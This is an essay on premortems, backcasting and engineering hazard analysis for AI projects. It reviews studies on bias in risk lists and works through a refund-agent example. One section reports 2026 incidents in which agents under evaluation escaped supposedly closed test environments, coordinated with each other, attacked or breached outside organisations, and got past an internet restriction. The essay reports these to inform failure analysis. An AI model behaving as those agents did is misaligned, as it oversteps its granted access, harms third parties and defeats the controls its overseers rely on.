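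*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 0% for identifying unknown risks, because the framework did not commit the company to any procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. It did mention consulting experts, but not for that purpose. Such scores measure what a company has promised in writing, and a team could hold premortems that no public document mentions.

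### An experiment with practitioners' own projects

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, came closest to a controlled trial. ("RAI" is short for responsible AI.) In each of two tasks, they asked 29 practitioners to list harms that one of their own projects could cause and ways to prevent them. Everyone did the first task without help. During the second, some people saw two plain stories about harm that their system might cause, and others saw two "sticky" stories, meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. A language model wrote both kinds. In one sticky story, maintenance software puts off repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

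| Average per person | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The sticky stories did better on every measure. People who read them spent twice as long identifying harms on the second task. The paper's introduction reports ten times more time, but that figure apparently compares how much each group's time rose between the tasks.

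The result suggests that very specific disasters in a premortem prompt may not narrow people's thinking. Participants had two invented disasters involving their own system in front of them while they listed harms. Those with surprising stories named more new kinds of harm, though some may have come straight from the stories. A facilitator could show the team two strange, invented failures of its own system during the silent writing.

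The gain is about one more harm per person, and nobody checked whether the harms were likely. The tasks covered only fairness issues, such as who gets resources and which groups a system demeans. The comparison between the two kinds of story is sound because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The comparison with the no-story task is weaker because that task always came first, so people may have improved with practice.

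Before the experiment, Nahar and colleagues watched meetings at a technology organisation where a central group provided templates for assessing risk. Most data scientists ignored the templates. One team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. If managers made premortems compulsory, some teams would probably treat them the same way.

### Seventy workshops at Google

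*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops. About 1,000 people from product and research teams at Google attended them between 2019 and 2025. The workshops were meant to get engineers to treat the ethics of their work as their own responsibility.

A workshop lasts one or two days. Like a premortem, it begins with an imagined future, in this case a story written by the facilitators in which the team's technology is in use and its ethical problems have become visible. Participants play users, regulators or people who want to misuse the system, then discuss whose interests are at stake and what the team is unsure about. They finish by writing commitments that can go into the project's ordinary planning documents.

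To find out why some sessions went badly, the researchers studied facilitators' notes, workshop materials and interviews with facilitators and some participants. The first author also observed ten workshops. They picked out episodes in which a team took up the discussion, resisted it or passed responsibility to someone else, and sorted these into 24 ways a workshop can fail.

Several of the 24 problems would also hinder a premortem. Some participants felt that the workshop had been imposed on them, because a team lead had volunteered the team without asking everyone. Facilitators noticed this more in groups of 20 or more than in the recommended groups of 8 to 16. Other participants listened politely and then left the problem to someone else, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in". Teams tended to postpone the session when they were close to a launch, which is when a list of failure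 modes would have been most urgent.

Hierarchy was a recurring problem. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical questions as reasons for decisions he had already made. During the time for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The junior members mostly stayed silent. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior engineers by name to contribute. By the afternoon, those engineers were raising concerns that contradicted the manager's earlier points.

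This illustrates why premortems begin with silent writing and how easily one person can spoil it by typing in the wrong window. Calling on people by name is riskier, because in other sessions it produced short, reluctant answers.

Some teams that worked well together agreed quickly and discussed the issues less thoroughly, perhaps because disagreement would have strained their relationships. Yet follow-up interviews suggested that teams whose members were most comfortable speaking developed the most elaborate ideas. People can evidently get on well without feeling free to disagree, so a leader can't tell from a cheerful meeting whether team members would voice disagreement.

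The facilitators thought a workshop's success depended most on how well the story fit the project. A story set too far in the future had little to do with the decisions people faced that week. Teams that put specific commitments in their planning documents continued to pay attention to them in later project discussions, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect. This is consistent with the advice to give every premortem response an owner, though teams that were keener from the start may also have written better commitments.

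All of this comes from researchers who had a stake in the workshops' success, because they worked at Google when they developed or studied the programme. They acknowledge that they can't rule out self-serving judgements. They have no formal measure of outcomes, no systematic record of whether teams kept their commitments, and no data on teams that never volunteered. They call their 24 categories hypotheses, which seems right. Their account is useful for anticipating how a session might go wrong, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs or whether the remedies work. Because the workshops were about ethics in general, nobody counted the failure modes the workshops uncovered.

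### Rating risks alone and then together

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied the earlier decision of which AI system to build. They recruited 15 professionals with experience of AI products and divided them into four teams. Each team spent 90 minutes on six ideas for schools and universities, such as software that grades essays or watches pupils for signs of cheating.

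Working alone, participants first rated each idea. They answered 15 questions on a sheet about its value, costs, errors and possible harms, choosing high, medium or low and adding short comments. They had 15 minutes for three ideas, or about 20 seconds per question. The facilitator then showed everyone's ratings side by side, coloured so that disagreements stood out, and the team placed each idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

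All four teams rated the cheating detector and a system for evaluating teachers as high-risk and low-benefit. They usually rated a careers adviser and a programming assistant as low-risk and high-benefit. The teams agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking who would receive them. Participants said that rating the systems individually helped them form an opinion, but they lacked confidence in it until they heard their colleagues' reasons. Many changed their ratings afterwards.

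Agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers drew on a database of AI incidents to choose the risky ideas, so participants may have recognised controversies they had read about. Only one of the four teams included any data scientists. Quick agreement about risk could also be the premature consensus that Lange and colleagues describe. The study had no group that skipped the individual ratings, so it is unclear whether those ratings improved the result.

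The participants also noticed that the rating sheet had no question about laws and regulations, and they seemed almost puzzled by the omission. A fixed list of questions is quick to answer, but it needs a blank space at the end for concerns the list omits. A premortem, by contrast, is almost entirely open-ended, so nothing ensures that anyone thinks about regulation.

The interviews after the sessions may matter more than the ratings. Most participants said they had no part in deciding what new products their companies built. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision. Some participants complained privately to colleagues about whether the AI they were working on had any real value. A premortem is supposed to help people like these, who already have doubts but no place to express them, though it can't stop a board from overruling the team.

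The teams consisted of strangers who pretended to work for an invented education company and rated other people's ideas. Such role-play is common in this research, and participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) also imagined working for the company whose system they were discussing. It is easier to condemn an invented product than one you have spent a year on, so both studies probably make frank criticism look easier than it is.

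### Proposing a safety plan and breaking it

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, do an exercise that resembles a repeated premortem. They use it to think about a future AI system that matches or exceeds humans in general ability. No such system exists yet, so they can't learn which safety plans work by trying them.

The exercise has two phases. In the first, a person writes a plausible plan for how people could avoid a catastrophe. In the second, they make the plan more detailed and look for a fatal flaw. If they can fix the flaw, they revise the plan and check it again. If not, they start a new plan.

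One example begins with a proposal to build an "oracle", a system that answers questions but takes no actions. Six months later, a competitor might build a system that does act, and the plan includes nothing to prevent the resulting disaster. A revised plan would use the oracle's predictions to persuade the competitor to stop. The next round starts from the weak points of that plan, such as the possibility that the competitor doesn't believe the predictions.

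The same routine works on a smaller scale. After the shop's team adds a running total to stop double refunds, somebody asks about store credit, which the total doesn't include. In an ordinary premortem, the team would probably have stopped at the double refund, because they would have listed objections to the original plan without examining the repaired one.

Participants are supposed to rely on their own understanding and not assume that smarter people have already considered the problem. This might help a junior engineer as much as a student of alignment. But someone working alone is limited by their own imagination in both phases, so the method's advocates also recommend showing the plan to others.

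They argue for the exercise from their own experience and because they have no better source of feedback. Nobody appears to have tested whether it improves people's judgement. A test would be difficult, since the plans concern systems that don't exist and a "fatal" flaw may be fatal only in the critic's opinion. Researchers could instead test the exercise on ordinary software with hidden faults, and check people's answers against those faults.

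### The 2026 incidents as a check

In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI concluded in July that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the news agency Anadolu.

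Broadly, the assumption that failed was that the test environment was closed. At OpenAI, the assumption that the agents could not work together also failed.

Backcasting would very likely have brought out the first assumption. If the desired future is that the test has measured the agents' abilities and affected nobody outside, then a closed environment is an obvious condition, and an environment that isn't closed is an equally obvious way to fail. A premortem with the prompt "the evaluation has failed" might have produced more ordinary answers, such as tasks that were too easy or a scoring error. The prompt "the evaluation has harmed another company" would have led directly to the problem, but whoever wrote it would already have thought of the problem.

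The second assumption would have been harder to spot, because someone would have had to ask whether the agents could communicate and then imagine what hundreds of them might do together. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored, and few people would have written that reason on a premortem card.

Hindsight makes both incidents look easier to predict than they were. A team could list 40 equally obvious conditions for a sound test, and only after an incident would the one that failed seem to stand out. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, warn that people tend to imagine the future in too little detail to capture its complexity. Anyone who "predicts" the incidents after reading about them has far more detail than the teams had.

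A fair check would use lists that the teams wrote before the tests and a strict rule for what counts as a match. Under the criterion that Li and colleagues use for grouping incidents, "the test machines can reach the internet" would match, but "the agent does something unexpected" would not, because no single mechanism prevents everything unexpected. Under their instructions, the actual defect also takes priority over the failure to detect it. Without that rule, "we should have checked more carefully" would match every incident.

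The teams may already have known about the danger. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, two months after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, an agent in one of the company's training runs got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company lacked a barrier that worked, or a test that would have exposed the weakness in time, but by then it no longer needed a premortem to learn that an environment might not be closed.

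Part of the trouble may be that teams seldom write down assumptions like this. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* and found that the practitioners formed assumptions independently of each other and recorded them only vaguely. If one engineer assumes that another has closed the connection, neither has a reason to check.

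### What makes AI failures hard to foresee

Some of what an AI team knows stops being true when the model changes. If the shop replaces the model in the refund agent, the agent may interpret a complaint differently even though its rules and permissions are the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a model that can take in much longer texts. Such a model may handle tasks that earlier models couldn't, which changes the risks even in areas the developer has already examined.

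Failures that involve new abilities are also hard to foresee, because people struggle to imagine a system doing something they have never seen one do. Engineers who had only seen agents work alone had little reason to imagine 700 of them cooperating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to advanced AI, notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers of these systems should identify. Chemical plant engineers, by contrast, can start from a long record of fires and leaks.

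A team can partly avoid having to predict an agent's abilities by asking what the agent could do at most with its permissions. The answer depends on accounts, payments and network connections, which the team can inspect. The refund agent has the same access as a support employee, so it could open every customer's account, whether or not today's model would. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' published frameworks concentrate on what models can do and are inclined to do, and address less systematically how they are configured and where they are used. This method can fail because the written list of permissions may be wrong, as the 2026 incidents illustrate.

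Experience also goes out of date quickly. In one of the Google workshops, a facilitator offered a solution based on machine-learning ideas the field had abandoned years earlier, and the engineers visibly lost interest. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners increasingly keep internal databases of incidents and model failures. Teams would benefit from reading these before silent writing, but each entry describes a particular model, often one the company no longer uses.

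Outdated reassurances about a model are more dangerous than outdated worries. If someone writes that the agent can't add, and the new model can, the team wastes an hour on a test. But "It gives up after two failed attempts" may have been true of last year's model, and a team that relied on it may have left out a safeguard. It helps to note next to each reassurance which model it came from and who saw the behaviour, so that the team knows what to test again when the supplier announces a replacement.

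## Which biases distort the list a team produces?

A team can write a long and sincere list of failures that is still heavily biased. People explain failures in ways that avoid blaming themselves, lose ideas while others are talking, and overlook anything their headings leave out. Afterwards, the length of the list can change how safe the plan feels, and the team may not keep a record because it fears who might read it. Backcasting introduces other distortions because it starts from success.

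### Blaming things outside the team

When people explain their own failure, even an imaginary one, they can protect their self-respect by naming causes they couldn't have controlled. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias. *Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, tested whether premortems encourage it. The poster covers a pilot and three preregistered studies, for which the researchers filed their plans in advance. The pilot and studies together had 2,345 participants.

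All the participants worked alone, on something that mattered to them personally. In one study, 937 people predicted results in the basketball playoffs, and in another, 708 made predictions about fantasy football. Another 615 set a health goal, and 85 people in the pilot tried to solve anagrams. Everyone except the people with health goals could earn money by doing well.

After setting a prediction or goal, some participants imagined that they had failed and gave at least two reasons for the failure. Others explained an imagined success, an exercise the researchers call a "preparade". A comparison group either imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing some research or changing a prediction.

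The people who did a premortem were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. A larger share of the reasons they gave were outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. But they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

Some of those outside causes may have been accurate. Someone predicting basketball results can't affect whether a star player gets injured. The contrast was also sharpest with people who had imagined success, so part of the difference may exist because those people took too much credit. To separate bias from good judgement, researchers would have to compare the reasons people gave with the actual causes of their failures. The health goals are the most similar to a project, because a person's own effort matters more there.

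In a team, a cause outside one person's control is often a colleague's responsibility. The engineer might write that support staff approved refunds without reading them, while the head of support writes that the software kept no running total. Each leaves out her own part in the failure, but their two cards together cover both problems. A mixed group may therefore correct some of the bias, though the studies did not test groups. A mixed group won't help when everyone blames somebody outside it, such as the company that supplies the model.

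The facilitator can ask which decision by the team allowed each outside cause to do damage. "The supplier changed the model" then becomes "we let the new model answer customers before we had run our tests on it", which the shop can do something about. Asking the whole team is probably better than asking whoever wrote the card, since a person who feels accused has more reason to look for excuses. No experiment appears to have tested this remedy.

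The research still seems to lack a full paper. *Problems with Premortems* has an entry in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings. In her October 2023 CV, Gandhi (2023) retitled the project "Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences" and reported that a final field experiment was in progress. In a later CV, Gandhi (2025) lists awards and talks from the project but no paper about premortems among her publications, working papers or selected current research. The large samples and preregistration are good reasons to take the findings seriously. However, the result on blame depends on how the researchers decided which reasons were outside a person's control, and a full paper would let others check those decisions.

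### Waiting, following and deferring

In an open discussion, only one person can speak at a time. If six people share twelve minutes, each speaks for two minutes on average and spends the other ten listening while trying to remember their own idea, which leaves little attention for thinking of another. Some forget what they were going to say, and others decide it no longer fits the conversation.

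Psychologists who study brainstorming call this production blocking. It is a leading explanation for the well-established finding that people who work separately and then pool their lists usually come up with more ideas than the same number of people talking together. Silent writing largely solves the problem, because all six people can use the full twelve minutes.

It does less to reduce the influence of early speakers. Jørgensen describes one of his own experiments, in which professional software developers answered unrelated questions before estimating how much work several projects would take. Some questions were about similarity, such as which city is most like another, and others were about averages, such as people's average height. Developers who had just thought about similarity were much more likely to base their estimates on the single most similar project they could recall. If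 unrelated questions can change how professionals estimate work, a project leader who opens with "the model wasn't accurate enough" may well get more reasons about accuracy.

Silent writing ensures that everyone has some ideas on paper before hearing that first remark. But after hearing three reasons about the model, a support employee may skip her card about refunds that nobody checks, because it now seems off the subject. Ideas that occur to people during the round also tend to follow the ones they have just heard, which can be useful. The head of support may not remember how often unhappy customers write in until the engineer mentions that the software has no running total, and connecting the two points reveals the double refund.

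Deference to rank is harder to fix by having people write down their reasons. In Klein's procedure, the project manager speaks first, and people read their own cards aloud, so everyone knows who wrote each reason. A junior engineer who has written "our manager promised this launch date without asking us" must still decide whether to say it in front of the manager.

The leader can instead speak last. A facilitator can also collect unsigned cards, shuffle them and read them out. This protects people better, although in a team of six the subject or handwriting may reveal who wrote a card. When people vote by putting sticky notes on a board one after another, they can see the manager's choices. To avoid this, everyone can write down their choices before anyone reveals them.

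Some people distort the list on purpose. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, draw on many premortems of American defence strategies and plans to warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan, or to drag out the process in a futile effort to remove every risk. Silent writing makes this easier because nobody interrupts. Someone who wants the refund agent cancelled could fill ten cards while a colleague describes one real fault. Asking for a test of each reason limits the damage, though the tests still take up the team's time.

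The experiments by Gallop, Veinott and others compared whole procedures, so they can't show how much silent writing contributes. A team can partly answer this by keeping every card, including those nobody read out. If people write 60 cards and 15 of them contain reasons that never reached the shared list in any form, the round has lost a quarter of what they wrote. This count leaves out worries they did not dare to write down.

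### Headings that hide what is missing

Sorting cards under headings makes a list easier to read but can also make it look complete. The best-known experiment on this problem used fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into groups of causes and then into narrower ones. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such a diagram for a car that fails to start.

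The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Cases from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", but the estimate for that category grew by only about half as much as it should have.

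For example, if the three missing branches had accounted for 36 of the 100 cases, the mechanics would have added about 18 to "all other problems" and spread the other 18 over the branches they could still see. People who weren't mechanics made a much larger error.

The mechanics' estimates should not have depended on how someone drew the diagram, but the experiment doesn't show which version led to more accurate estimates. Judging that would require records of why cars fail to start. A shortened tree leads people to underrate the causes it omits, but a full tree might also lead them to overrate the causes it names.

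*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, but still didn't allow for them fully. This is discouraging for AI teams, who may have less expertise to draw on. A mechanic may have dealt with thousands of cars that wouldn't start, but nobody at the shop has watched thousands of refund agents fail, so the shop's engineers may be closer to ordinary drivers than to mechanics on this task.

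Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, people may be unable to think of the causes that the tree omits. Under ambiguity, they may be unsure where a cause belongs and, for example, count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Under credibility, they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

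The right remedy depends on the explanation. A team needs someone with different experience if people can't think of the missing causes, and clearer headings if they put causes in the wrong place. Too much trust in the list could be the main problem when a company's safety department hands out an official risk template, because people may take a blank row as proof that they have finished. The facilitator can then explain who wrote the template and for what kind of system, since a template written for chatbots might have no heading for payments.

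Using headings only after the silent writing should help with all of this. If several cards don't fit under any heading, the headings are incomplete. If a heading has no cards, the team can ask whether that part of the system is safe or whether nobody present knows enough about it. The facilitator can also cover the other cards and give people five minutes to write only about "everything else". The fault-tree experiments suggest this category needs extra attention, but they don't show whether five more minutes would produce real failure modes.

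### When a longer list makes the plan feel safer

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of reasons for it. The first three reasons a project might fail come quickly, but the twelfth may take a long search. A person who struggles to find it may conclude that failure is unlikely.

Jørgensen recounts a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz, in which students listed ways they could fail an upcoming exam. Students who had to list twelve ways predicted better results than those who had to list three, and were significantly more over-optimistic about when they would finish preparing. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2002 experiment by Sanna and other colleagues about a historical war between British and Gurkha forces. People who gave two thoughts about a different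 outcome came to consider it more likely, while people who had to give ten considered it less likely.

Jørgensen's own four experiments suggest a similar effect among professionals. The table compares the groups that put less and more effort into identifying risks. It gives the average number of risks they listed and the median estimates they made immediately afterwards.

| Participants | Risks listed (less effort / more effort) | Estimated hours of work | Estimated chance of success |
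|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

The Polish results show most clearly that the lower estimates were also less accurate. Four companies had earlier built almost the same software, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' estimates were far too optimistic, and the group that had thought more about risks was less accurate.

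Each difference by itself could be due to chance, since the one-sided *p*-values ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Jørgensen argues that the four results support each other because they point in the same direction and come from different countries and tasks. A rough calculation using Stouffer's method, a standard way of pooling separate tests, gives a combined *p*-value of about 0.02 for the chance of success and about 0.06 for the hours of work. The effect on confidence is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

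But difficulty in thinking of reasons may not be the cause. The exam students had to come up with twelve, whereas Jørgensen's participants could stop when they ran out of ideas. In Ukraine, the two groups' lists were also almost the same length. Another of his explanations is that working on risks makes people feel in control. Before the Ukrainian experiment, 72% of the less-effort group and 69% of the more-effort group rated their general skill as a developer as good or very good. Afterwards, 64% and 74%, respectively, gave themselves those ratings for the task they had just estimated. The pattern was similar in Vietnam and Poland.

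The developers in Vietnam who put in more effort began by spending at least five minutes recalling what had gone wrong in similar projects, yet their median estimate was 40 hours lower than the other group's. A team that studies old incidents before a premortem may find more causes of failure, but the same exercise may not produce a more realistic schedule.

These results are compatible with the fall in confidence after premortems if the first few reasons lower confidence and later ones restore some of it. In *Problems with Premortems*, participants needed to give only two reasons, so most probably stopped before reasons became hard to find.

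The premise of a premortem may matter too. A trivial item at the end of an ordinary risk list reminds the team that most problems are small. In a premortem, the same item is supposed to help explain a disaster, so it may be less reassuring. The kind of plan could also matter. Jørgensen's tasks held few surprises, but a team that discovers on its twelfth card that the agent can open any customer's account has good reason to become less confident.

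An experiment could test the effect of list length by asking some premortem participants for three reasons and others for twelve. If the difficulty of thinking of reasons affects confidence, those asked for twelve should end up more confident in the plan. Until someone runs this test, facilitators would do well to avoid quotas. If everyone had to give ten reasons, an accountant who knows one serious problem thoroughly would have to add nine weak ones, which would distract from it.

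Jørgensen also thinks the effect may fade as time passes between identifying risks and making an estimate, though he didn't test this. The shop could hold its premortem on Monday and set the launch date on Thursday, when the last few cards are less fresh in people's minds.

### The cost of keeping no record

People who expect outsiders to read a list may write a safer one. Miller and Rosenblum's solution was to hold premortems quietly in a trusted group and keep no written record. They also applied the premortem to the exercise itself and imagined three dangers. Participants could water the plan down. Opponents inside government could tell the secretary of defence that the strategy is obviously flawed, since the group needed no more than an hour to find a dozen major problems. News of the exercise could also leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy.

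A company that builds AI has similar worries. Suppose the shop's premortem list includes "a customer burns her hand after following the agent's advice", and six months later a customer is burned that way. Her lawyer could use the list as evidence against the shop, particularly if the shop had done nothing about the risk. A team member who thinks of this during the silent writing may leave the risk out, and the shop would lose its chance to prevent the accident.

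Without a record, the team can't compare its list with later complaints and incidents and has to rely on memory, which hindsight bias makes unreliable. As a result, it never learns which kinds of failure it tends to miss. A new employee can't read about the failures the team considered and rejected, and the next team may repeat the discussion or never have it.

The effect is visible in Miller and Rosenblum's own evidence. Between 2002 and 2007, Miller led an outside group that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. He and Rosenblum write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the group always learned something new from a premortem. But without a list from each session, nobody else can judge how important the new points were or whether other methods would have found them.

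A team can keep the information it needs for learning and still give people some protection. For example, it can destroy the handwritten cards and keep a typed list without names. It can also record the tests and changes that follow from each failure mode. A test such as "Send 40 reports of dangerous products to the agent" sounds much less alarming in a newspaper than a story about a burnt hand, and it shows that the company took the danger seriously. But it is of little use for measuring precision unless somebody also records the failure mode and the result of the test.

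Alternatively, one person outside the team could keep the full list sealed until a fixed date, such as three months after launch. This prevents colleagues from using the list against the project during approval, but a court could still obtain it. A company should tell participants truthfully who could read what they write. If it promises secrecy and the list then comes out, participants will probably leave sensitive risks out of the next premortem.

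### How a happy ending distorts backcasting

People who want something to happen tend to believe that it will. Jørgensen considers the evidence for such wishful thinking strong, and it can affect backcasting from the first step, when the team describes the future it wants. The shop's team might describe a future in which "customers explain their problem clearly and attach a photograph". The shop can't make customers do that, but once the sentence is part of the desired future, people may plan around it as if it were a fact.

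The team can mark each part of its description of success as something it can bring about, something it can influence or something it only hopes for. It can then start by asking what would happen if each hope proved false. For example, if the team hopes customers will attach photographs and they don't, the agent may reject honest claims for lack of evidence, a failure mode the team can test. Nobody seems to have measured whether marking hopes this way produces better lists.

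Imagining success may also bias the list of conditions towards the team's own work. In *Problems with Premortems*, people who explained a success gave fewer reasons outside their control than people who explained a failure. A team that backcasts may therefore remember the rules it has to write and the samples it has to check, but forget that the supplier must keep the model available and the payment company must not change its software without notice. A premortem should have the opposite bias, which is a reason to do both. The participants weren't planning a project, though, so it's only a guess that the two biases would balance.

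A team may become attached to one path later, after working out a convincing route to the future it wants. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people explained data about whether taking risks makes someone a better or worse firefighter. They kept believing the conclusion they had explained even after hearing that the data were fake. Explaining how its plan succeeded could have the same effect on a team.

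More recent evidence is less worrying. Munnich and colleagues gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students short descriptions of four studies. Some participants also read the results, and others read the results with an explanation. Everyone then had to explain how each study might have turned out differently. Knowing the result, with or without an explanation, did not reliably make this harder. But the participants had no stake in the studies, while a development team may already have presented its route to senior managers.

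To loosen its attachment to the original route, the team can work out two other routes to the same future. The 2002 experiment on the Gurkha war suggests that asking for a couple is better than asking for ten, because having to produce ten could make every alternative seem far-fetched. At the shop, the original route might have the agent decide every refund. In a second route, the agent could gather the facts and an employee could decide. In a third, the agent could decide the ten most common kinds of request and pass on the rest.

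Comparing these routes also shows which conditions the goal depends on. All three need a current record of the order, so an outdated record threatens the goal whichever route the shop chooses. Only the original route needs written rules for how the agent settles every kind of request. If the team had considered only that route, it would have treated gaps in the rules as a problem for the lawyers and missed the option of letting the agent decide fewer cases.

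## How do premortems and backcasting compare with engineering hazard analysis?

A premortem relies on what the participants can think of. In hazard analysis, engineers start from a description of the system, such as a list of its functions or a diagram of its data, and go through it piece by piece. If the description shows that a refund agent keeps a log, the team will get to the log without anyone having to remember it.

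This should help with mundane parts of a system that nobody would think to include in a story about failure. But the analysis can miss problems caused by anything the system description omits. In the backcasting example, telephone staff issued refunds through a separate program. If the shop's diagram leaves out that program, engineers can examine every box without noticing the double refunds it causes. A support employee in a premortem might mention them.

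Backcasting shares features with both premortems and hazard analysis. The team goes through a list of conditions and negates each one, but it derives the list from its goal rather than from how the system is built.

### FMEA: one function at a time

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps, which the shop could follow like this:

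1. The team lists the system's functions, one of which is to answer messages about products.
2. It lists the ways each function can go wrong. For example, the agent might answer a report of a dangerous product without passing it to an employee.
3. It names the effect, a burnt hand, and scores its severity from 1 to 10.
4. It names the cause, instructions that don't cover dangerous products, and scores how often the failure is likely to occur.
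5. It lists the controls that could reveal the failure and scores how hard the failure would be to notice.
6. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, or RPN.
7. It decides what to do about each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers.

The formula is:

> RPN = occurrence × severity × detectability

On the shop's scale, a detectability of 10 means staff would almost certainly miss the failure. The team should write this on the score sheet, because published instructions differ. In Rismani and colleagues' version, 10 means staff are most likely to detect the failure. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues' (2017) *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* uses a five-point scale on which higher scores also mean easier detection. A team that multiplied those scores as printed would give higher priority to failures it was more likely to catch.

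Suppose the team scores two failure modes of the refund agent:

| Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers a report of a dangerous product without passing it on | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |
| The agent refunds the same order more than once | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |

The two failures get the same priority, although one can injure a customer and the other costs the shop money. Three scores from 1 to 10 can multiply to 252 in nine ways, with a severity of 4, 6, 7 or 9, so someone who sees only the final number can't tell how severe the failure is.

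The tie comes from multiplying scores that rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not twice as bad, so *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that multiplying such scores has no sound mathematical meaning. As a result, small changes can reorder the failures. If the team decides that it underrated both severities by one point, the dangerous product's score rises to 280 and the double refund's to 294. The double refund now ranks higher, even though both severities rose by the same amount.

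Real analyses produce similar results. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* includes a British hospital's table of failures in lung radiotherapy. Treating the wrong patient has the maximum severity score of 10, but the other two scores are both 2, so its RPN is only 40 out of a possible 1,000.

The same table shows a second number beside the RPN. It appears to be made by subtracting one from each score and writing the digits side by side, with severity first, so the wrong patient becomes 911. Likewise, the shop's dangerous product would be 836 and the double refund 565. Ranking by this number always puts the more severe failure first. This is safer for injuries, but a failure of severity 9 that might happen once in ten years would come before one of severity 8 that happens every day.

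The scores are also matters of opinion. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of the same team gave considerably different scores, and that the order of the failures depended on how the scores were combined. They suggest that teams discuss their scores until they agree, since this brings out people's reasons. As in a premortem, everyone should write down an answer before the discussion starts.

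Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, reviewed the use of FMEA in health care and advised against using its numerical scores to set priorities. They thought the stage in which people from different professions map a process together was probably valuable. The shop could follow that advice by listing functions, failure modes, causes and effects, then ranking the failures by severity and discussion.

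### STPA: a command given at the wrong moment

Sulaman and colleagues point out that FMEA generally deals with one cause of an effect at a time. The double refund happens only when two causes combine, the missing running total and customers who keep writing about one order. Each part of the system does what its designer intended, so a team that asks how each part could break may find nothing wrong.

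Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. The team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and systems give each other and the information they get back. At the shop, the agent sends refund commands to the refund software and receives each order's history in return. The diagram also includes employees, because they approve refunds above $200.

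For every command, the team asks whether harm could follow if:

- nobody gives the command when the system needs it;
- someone or something gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

An answer to any of these is an unsafe control action. For the command "pay this refund", one such action would be:

> The agent orders a refund while an earlier refund for the same order is still on its way.

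The command would be right for another order, but the circumstances make it unsafe for this one. The team then works out how the situation could arise. The order history might update only overnight, two copies of the agent might be answering the same customer, or the model might misread "refund pending" as "refund refused". The team can use these scenarios to write a requirement, such as that the refund software must hold any second payment until the order's history is complete.

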